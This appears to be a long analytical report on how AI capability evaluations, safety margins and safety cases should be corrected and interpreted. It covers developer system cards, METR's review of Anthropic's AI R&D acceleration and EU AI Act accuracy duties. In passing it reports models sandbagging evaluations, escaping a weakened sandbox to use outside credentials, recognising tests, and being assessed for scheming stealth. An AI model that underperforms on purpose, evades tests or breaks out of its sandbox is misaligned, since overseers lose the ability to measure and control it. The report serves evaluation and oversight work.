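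Sandbagging is harder to correct for. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is out of date, since OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without detection when told to. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions should bring out much of its hidden ability, but this may fail if the solutions are poor examples for that model. Testers then can't know how much ability is still hidden, so they can't add a sensible number of points for it. It is better to treat sandbagging as a reason to doubt the whole test.

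### A margin below the danger threshold

Goemans and colleagues propose "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" to protect against secret improvements and private training data. In the example, the developer might act as soon as the model reaches 55%, which leaves a safety margin of five points below the apprentices' level of 60%. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks developers to keep a safety margin.

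New measurements should replace a correction but not a margin, even if both are five points. If the assessor adds five points to the score because the testers didn't fine-tune the model, and the testers then fine-tune it, the measured gain should replace those five points. The margin should stay even after every known gap has been measured, because it covers mistakes that nobody has identified. The simplest way to keep the two apart is to add corrections to the score, subtract the margin from the threshold, and write down the reason for each. A developer that both lowers the threshold and raises the score because it expects better harnesses has counted their effect twice.

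AISI warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and the model's honesty could then change the conclusion. Those doubts are unlikely to matter much if a model still scores 10% after thorough elicitation, but the developer of a model that scores 54% would do better to argue from safeguards.

### Doubt about the argument itself

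The claims in the template are either true or false, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely they are to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore recommends attaching a probability to the top claim and applies this to the cyber inability argument. Engineers had the same problem with safety software, and in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out what can be concluded from a claim that an expert only partly trusts.

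Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. Let y be the claimed failure probability, here 0.0001, and x the doubt, here 0.01. If the claim is true, the worst possibility is that the system fails with probability y. If the claim is false, the expert has said nothing about how bad the system is, so the cautious assumption is that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

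(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This comes to 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. A claim of 1 in 10,000 held with 99% confidence therefore supports a figure about a hundred times worse. Almost all of the 0.0101 comes from the 1% doubt, so strengthening the claim to 1 in a million at the same confidence would hardly change the total. To support even 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the original claim.

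Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason less carefully. An engineer who was 99% confident of 1 in 100,000 might treat 1 in 1,000 as certain because that claim was a hundred times weaker. Under the formula, that engineer can also claim only about 1 in 100.

The formula assumes the worst about everything the expert didn't say, and Bishop and colleagues consider it too severe to be useful on its own. The result improves quickly with successful operation, because a system that always fails can't pass even one test. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 2,000 demands, which at first supports a claim of only about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the supported claim improves to about 1 in 1,700.

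AI developers can't count on this relief, because it requires test demands that represent real use and a scorer that never misses a failure, and both are often in doubt. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, 50 more clean tests are no evidence against that explanation.

The cautious figure is also for a single demand. Over many demands, doubt about the argument is one risk shared by all of them. If the expert's claim is true, a hundred demands carry only about a 1% risk in total, and if it is false, the worst case is that the system fails at once. The chance of at least one failure is therefore at most about 2%. Treating the demands as a hundred separate risks of 1 in 100 would wrongly put it at 64%.

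### What nuclear regulators accept

The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, originally needed its main protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts in the early 1990s couldn't agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system that did the same job could support a stronger reliability claim. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

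The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now limits such claims in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. The guide gives 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest rate that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques. Without a robust justification, the limit is 3 failures in 10 demands. Both figures are cautious, which ONR defines as having 95% to 99% confidence.

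Taken literally, the doubt formula would turn ONR's best case into a figure between 1 in 20 and 1 in 100. But ONR expects such a claim to be supported by excellent development practice, a thorough independent examination of the software and, for the most important functions that need two different systems, one system that doesn't use a computer. Protection software also does a narrow job, and ONR expects its designers to keep it as simple as possible. A developer that claims 1 in 10,000 for a language model is asking for the same trust with much less of this support.

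### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A vendor reports that its coding agent solves 80% of the tasks in a benchmark, and a company wants to know how many of its own software requests the agent would complete. From separate studies, the company estimates that its smaller budget would preserve 90% of the successes, that its own tools and wording would preserve 85%, and that its reviewers would accept 60% of working changes. Multiplying gives

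80% × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.60 = 37%

The company then runs the agent on 400 randomly chosen requests from last year, with its own budget and tools, and has its reviewers judge the results. They accept 184, or 46%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 51%. The 37% estimate was too low because the requests that the agent fails on a small budget are mostly hard ones, and reviewers would have rejected many solutions to those anyway. The corrected claim is that, with the company's budget and tools, its reviewers would accept about 41% to 51% of the agent's changes for requests like last year's, and a cautious manager would plan on 41%.

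A safety assessor has the opposite problem with a model that solved 30% of a set of security exercises. The danger threshold is the apprentices' 60%, and before testing the developer chose a margin of five points. The assessor's corrections are as follows:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Published score, with simple prompts and a small budget | 30% |
| New test on 200 exercises, with tools, fine-tuning and a large budget together | 44% |
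| Expected score a year after release, if similar models gained 5 to 10 points | 51.5% |
| Upper end, allowing for sampling error and the range of gains | 58% |
| Limit after the margin | 55% |
| Danger threshold | 60% |

For the upper end, the assessor adds the expected gain to the new score and allows for both uncertainties at once, giving a level that the assessor thinks the score has a 95% chance of staying below. The published score was half the danger threshold, but the corrected one is inside the margin. The developer therefore shouldn't claim inability. An honest summary would be: "With the tools and money available to a skilled criminal, this model could come close to an apprentice's level within a year, so its safety depends on our safeguards."

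The assessor's estimate leaves only about a 1% chance that the model passes 60% within the year. But the estimate relies on the exercises representing real attacks and on the model not sandbagging. If the assessor gives a 10% chance that one of those assumptions is false, the doubt formula raises the 1% to

0.10 + 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.01 = 10.9%

Testing the model on thousands more exercises could at best reduce this to 10%. Evidence that the exercises predict success in real attacks could reduce it much further.

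### Objections to combining corrections

Multiplying the factors can count the same weakness more than once, as in the company's 37%, which makes the product too low. The best solution is to estimate their joint effect by changing all the conditions in one test. When that is impossible, the assessor should at least ask which failures the factors have in common. The product can also be too high. For example, if a small budget also leads the agent to skip its own checks, reviewers will reject more of its work than the separate studies suggest.

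Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards usually overstates the protection they give together. Suppose a developer has three filters that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through, but if the same disguise gets attacks past all three, 1 in 10 does. ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of this kind of calculation. Three low-grade computer systems that each fail on 30% of demands would together fail on 2.7% if their failures were independent, but ONR does not accept a claimed failure rate below about 10% for such a combination, because their software might share a fault.

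Caution at every step can make almost any system look unacceptable. In the inability example, the upper end of the sampling interval was 51%, and the largest gain after release was 10 points. Adding them gives 61%, above the danger threshold. But it is unlikely that the test understated the model by the full seven points and that attackers also achieve the largest gain. Allowing for both uncertainties together gave 58%. An assessor should therefore carry ranges through the calculation and apply caution once, at the end. Nuclear engineers similarly use best estimates to model the risk of a whole plant and cautious figures to judge a particular safety system. A research report on ONR's website recommends modelling software in finer detail, partly to reduce excessive caution.

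The objection that most of the factors are guesses is harder to answer. Nobody had measured the gain of 5 to 10 points in the example, and a table can make a guess look like a measurement. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on risk for this reason, arguing that such limits would make the field look more rigorous than it is.

Sensitivity analysis, changing one assumption at a time to see whether the decision changes, is a partial reply because it can be useful even if the 58% upper end is inaccurate. Testing 400 exercises instead of 200 would lower the upper end only to about 56%, still above the 55% limit. If the gain after release were 0 to 5 points, the upper end would be about 53%, and the developer could claim inability. The decision therefore depends on a guess about progress after release, and the assessor should say so and look for evidence about that progress before running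 more exercises.

If the assessor can't justify even a range, they can state the claim in words, but it should still be specific. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable under all conditions, so a claim is useful only if it is explicit about what it covers. Words can also hide disagreement, because two people who accept that a risk is "low" may have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

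### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the argument in two parts. A model with its own goals would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, and DeepMind's tests indicate that Gemini lacks these abilities.

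The reviewers dispute the need for exceptional stealth, citing accidents in which one bad change got past ordinary checks. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The damage depended on access to an important system, and nobody involved had to hide anything.

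How damaging these examples are depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind's paper doesn't define. The reviewers chose their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion for a single incident. Of CrowdStrike and Knight Capital, only CrowdStrike exceeds it. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harm as something that significantly harms humanity, and both accidents may fall short of that standard. The missing definition is a serious gap in the case, because without it nobody can tell whether the argument needs to exclude accidents like these.

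The reviewers expressed their correction to the test results in words. They found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show exceptional stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The evidence lost strength because the tests were narrow and overlapped, and because DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging. It was also unclear whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and other software. An assessor can't set an upward correction without knowing what tools the system will have.

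They tried to quantify this downgrade but published no point estimates in their main findings, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence weren't independent, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who did the exercise found it valuable as a discipline, although its outputs weren't directly useful. This is good evidence for the objection about false precision, at least when the main uncertainty is whether the tests are valid.

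DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own and still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it didn't estimate how likely they were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. It gave no value for x in the doubt formula. The reviewers also argue that tests of a finished model can't justify a high-stakes release without evidence about how the developer works and supervises its systems. Nuclear regulators take a similar view of software. According to a document on ONR's website, it is widely accepted that safety assessment can't stop at testing the finished code.

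The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument, so their report isn't a neutral summary. They also held the safety case to the standard for a real release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. They praised the case for its clear structure and for its openness about possible defeaters, which gave outsiders much more to criticise.

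### Borrowed terms

Some safety engineers object to AI developers using the term "safety case" at all. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), a paper from the AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but drop its requirements. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, usually through elected representatives and regulators, and a safety case then shows that a system stays within that limit. The paper points out that DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set a target for its safeguards.

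They contrast the companies' general claims about catastrophe with safety integrity levels, which specify how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. Level 1 allows failure on 1% to 10% of demands, and level 4 on 0.001% to 0.01%. Refusing all 520 AdvBench prompts doesn't qualify a model for level 2, which allows 0.1% to 1%, even though the upper bound on its failure rate for such prompts is 0.57%. The levels concern demands in real service, and attackers don't choose their requests at random from AdvBench.

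The criticism about limits applies to the inability template. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that deciding how much risk is acceptable is outside their scope. The apprentices' 60% in the worked example shows where a model might start to make attackers more capable, but nobody has agreed how much of the resulting harm is tolerable. So even a perfectly corrected score can't show that a model is safe enough until someone with the authority sets that limit.

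Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that safety depends on the particular use, so tests of general capability can't establish it. Habli and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to work on advanced AI, likewise want such tests to be one part of a safety case covering the whole system and its setting. This argument holds for a hospital or an army choosing a system. It is less decisive for misuse, because a developer can't know what criminals will do with a public model and has to reason from what the model makes possible. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military systems, where the intended use is easier to specify.

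Using the terms correctly wouldn't be enough either. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer, and that organisations often adopt them because they seem sensible. A safety case may do little for safety when an organisation treats it as paperwork. The official review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted this danger.

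## What developers report about their own figures

To correct a developer's figure or use it in a safety case, a reader needs to know the test conditions, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, how uncertain the result is, what margin the developer keeps, and how the developer got from the score to its conclusion. The newest system cards and risk reports contain more of this information than those of 2025, but their weakest part is still the explanation of how the score led to the conclusion.

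### Rerunning the developers' tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked whether developers exaggerate their scores. It ran GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science benchmark, on one model from each of eight developers. None of the published scores differed significantly from Epoch's own. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch measured 84.5%.

The check could have missed small exaggerations. Epoch's standard errors range from 2 to 3.2 points, so the check would flag a published score only if it was about 4 to 6 points too high. Seven of the developers had published a score themselves (Mistral had endorsed another evaluator's), and six of those seven scores were higher than Epoch's. The average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance and is too small to affect most decisions.

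Epoch covered only one benchmark and no models newer than 2025, but the nominal figures it covered were accurate. Readers therefore have more reason to ask which conditions the scores apply to than to doubt the scores.

### Test conditions and elicitation

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared how eight developers reported their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their elicitation, but the institute found no mention of it from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Those five may have done some without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell how far to raise their scores to allow for a capable attacker.

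Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests, and either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in tests of machine-learning research. Both sets of runs total about 32 hours. OpenAI listed the extra training, harnesses and prompts it used for GPT-5 but didn't specify in the system card which it used in each test, so readers can't tell whether a low score followed a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

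Details like these can change a score substantially. Google DeepMind once reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another set of research tasks, although METR had already obtained 0.51 with the previous model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. On one set of Meta's cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised performance from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. These are extreme cases, so they don't show how large a typical correction should be.

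OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra is more explicit about test conditions, such as which safeguards OpenAI left out of its refusal tests.

Anthropic also reported useful test conditions for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. With a sample this large, the sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way. Anthropic's headline gain of 10.2% is relative to Opus 5.5's rate. The absolute gain is 8.3 percentage points, and Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer vulnerabilities.

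The lead may not extend to other security work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic puts the model roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other evaluations, and that footnote is probably a better guide for buyers than the headline. The vulnerabilities were also already public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

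### The counts behind the percentages

Readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a percentage alone. In nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. None of the nine gave the correlation between related prompts, which readers need to work out the effective sample size. She calls the review preliminary, and at least one of the documents dates from 2023.

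She proposes a template of 22 fields that developers would fill in for each kind of harm. She argues that this would mostly require them to report what they have already measured. That is true of the counts and the number of answers per prompt, but measuring how often an attack succeeds against a model known to be acceptable would take new experiments. Developers could start by reporting the counts.

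OpenAI's card for Astra, published after Kaur's preprint, partly answers the criticism. It gives both numbers for a test of whether Astra would attack outside targets, though those counts come from AISI, which ran the test, rather than OpenAI.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is about four scenarios, too few to separate the two models, but the fall from 21% is far too large to be chance.

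Turning the 3.1% into a rate for ordinary work is harder. Most of the scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so the incentive to escape was much stronger than usual, and the rate may be too high. It may instead be too low, because the model's outputs more often expressed suspicion of a test than those of earlier Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

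### From a score to a conclusion

The main objection to the 2025 reports was that developers didn't explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, yet OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests with no human comparison. Neither company explained what result would have changed its conclusion.

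Both conclusions may still have been right, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from the leading models of mid-2025. But a reader couldn't have learned that from the developers' reports.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from an industry body, describes three ways to argue from tests to a conclusion:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe.
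- A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has people carry out a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model.

A high score on a knowledge test is consistent with low risk if the developer shows that some other bottleneck remains. OpenAI's report on o3 did not show this.

Anthropic now publishes more of its reasoning. Its policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability: a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below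 CB-2. The card for Claude Opus 5 has a separate section explaining Anthropic's decision about AI research.

The argument for Opus 5.5 relies largely on comparison with earlier models, and small increases can add up over a series of such comparisons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same verdict "with some uncertainty" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was then close to Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 improved a little on both. If each of five successive models were 10% more capable than the one before, the fifth would be 61% above the starting point, although no single step would look alarming.

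A limit fixed in advance would prevent this drift. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above. He quotes an exercise in which teams that included biologists worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, nearly double the 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the teams were still far from a workable plan. Without a limit on either measure, outsiders can't tell how close the model came to CB-2.

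The exercise's results may also need an upward correction. Teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model, and a determined attacker might fix those problems.

*Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach can include more kinds of evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable.

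### Acting on doubt

Test results near a threshold often leave the developer unsure whether the model has reached it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model at the "High" level for cyber risk, and described the classification as a precaution in the system card. In August it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical level in September. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, despite its earlier doubts about similar models.

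A precautionary "High" rating works much like a safety margin, so citing it as a measurement of what the model can do would be a mistake. It may also place unnecessary restrictions on legitimate users.

A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability is weaker than it sounds, because no finite test can strictly rule one out. How much readers learn from the statement depends on what the developer does next. OpenAI's pause gave it some practical meaning, but readers would have learned almost nothing if an ordinary release had followed.

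"Not crossed" is the most useful verdict for a reader and the easiest to get wrong. How sure a developer should be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. In the form that Kaur uses for release decisions, a developer should act as if the model has reached the threshold when

p > 1 / (1 + L)

Here p is the probability that the model has reached the capability threshold, and L is how many times worse it would be to miss this than to restrict a harmless model. If L is 100, the developer should act once p exceeds about 1%, and "some uncertainty" could easily mean more than that. But Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, so a precautionary decision may have made less practical difference than one would expect from the label. That depends on whether those safeguards would stop a well-resourced attacker as well as a novice.

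Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card also describes a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" for its cyber safeguards while the company works to reduce false alarms, but the card's summary doesn't give the margin's size. Later, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are equally robust. A drop in blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the claim of equal robustness needs separate evidence from attack tests.

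### Claude's 26% and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

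Anthropic had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The February figure is a partial check on the ratings. If the models had wrongly put a tenth of other work at AL4, that figure would have been at least 10%, but it was under 1%. A constant error of that size therefore can't explain the rise, though a growing error could, for instance if Anthropic changed the rating model or staff began to describe their work differently.

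The 26% is good evidence that Anthropic's researchers now work very differently, but it doesn't measure how fast the research advances. A task counts in full as soon as it passes from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement in the model could move many tasks to AL4 at once.

Anthropic also disclosed that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of its research agents' decisions in August. The agents made more than a billion decisions, so the monitor blocked over 21,000. The rate of bad decisions could be much higher or lower, depending on how many the monitor missed and how many blocks were false alarms.

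OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its measurements it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, with people directing it, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours had needed human intervention.

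The success rate without help is therefore less than half of the overall rate. For example, if the overall rate were 80%, the agents would have completed fewer than 40% of the tasks alone. "Intern" is a fair name for a system that needs this much supervision, but a research group that wants to leave agents running overnight should plan with the unassisted rate.

### Has Claude doubled the pace of research?

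Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary, a model reaches it if it can replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling the pace.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was well short of this. The model had saturated most of the older tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in that survey. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey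 would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.

Five employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated the miscount as a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

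Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction than before. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed for eleven months, and revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons because of it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the main threat models leave out cyber risk. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

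In the Opus 5.5 card in September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. METR was then partway through an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data, which ended in late October. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, it found that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Applying that share to the increase gives the pace due to AI alone:

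1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

Using the two ends of the interval gives a result between 1.4 and 2.4. The evidence is therefore compatible with both Anthropic's position and the opposite one, and the verdict depends partly on whether "doubling" refers to all the acceleration or only AI's share. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's decision in the Mythos 5.2 card not to treat it as crossed.

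Part of the disagreement comes from which models people count. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those are the models that speed up Anthropic's research, so they belong in an estimate of its pace, even though a system card normally describes a product.

METR cautions that the benchmark index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gives little weight to polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because the answers took little effort and individual output can rise much faster than a whole company's progress.

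### Why developers withhold evidence

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly the same day, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

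Safety is a plausible reason to withhold the causes of the speed-up. It is a much weaker reason to withhold sample sizes, survey wording or the result that would change a decision, because none of these would help a competitor build a better model. The commercial reason also favours a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

An outside assessor can vouch for some of what a developer won't publish. Before the release of GPT-5, OpenAI answered METR's checklist of questions about the model and its testing. METR explains in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. For the Anthropic assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

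## Legal duties to state expected performance

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to publish their sample sizes, elicitation methods and safety margins. Laws in the EU and the US now require them to disclose some of this information. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a realistic figure, because it makes sellers of certain systems state the accuracy a customer can expect. The rules for the most advanced models mainly require developers to explain how they assessed the risks.

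### Accuracy under the AI Act

The AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Article 15 requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says the provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* reproduces a recital that urges providers to keep this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Recitals explain the purpose of a law but do not create duties.

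Article 13 requires the provider to state in the instructions the accuracy at which it tested and validated the system "and which can be expected", along with "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

These duties do not apply yet because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU AI Act, they are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

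For a transistor, the equivalent of Article 13 would be a rating of 115 W and a warning that heat reduces it, without the 0.657 W per degree. Suppose a provider's tool for sorting job applications agrees with experienced recruiters on 92% of typed applications and 80% of scanned ones. If the instructions give both figures, an employer that receives 30% of its applications as scans can calculate what to expect:

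0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 80% = 88.4%

If the instructions give only the 92% figure and warn that scans may reduce accuracy, the employer knows the true figure is lower but doesn't know how much lower. The warning would probably satisfy the part of Article 13 about circumstances that affect accuracy, although a regulator could object that 92% isn't the accuracy this employer can expect.

The article also treats the tested accuracy and the expected accuracy as one number. A provider with only its own test data may not know that they differ. For example, only outside tests at hospitals showed how poorly Epic's first sepsis model performed. But the duty covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. Since Rabanser and colleagues showed that paraphrasing an instruction can change how well an agent performs, a provider could hardly call that effect unforeseeable.

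Providers also choose the metric. For a sepsis alarm, a provider could declare either the AUROC or the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, but a ward would need the second to know how many false alarms to expect. Article 15 leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and sets no minimum score.

A more specific rule would be hard to write. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, points out that general but useful criteria are "inherently difficult" to derive because these systems use many different techniques for very different purposes. It recommends agreeing on common elements, such as the main categories of information that every provider should supply. That would make instructions easier to compare, but the employer still couldn't learn from a shared list of categories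 how scans affect the 92% figure.

### The safety margin in the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include loss of human control and help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this.

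Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer normally defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then decides whether each risk is acceptable, keeping a safety margin. The margin has to take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- the sources of risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
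- the assessment itself, including under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
- the safeguards, which people may get round or switch off.

The Code doesn't set a number. The margin has to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

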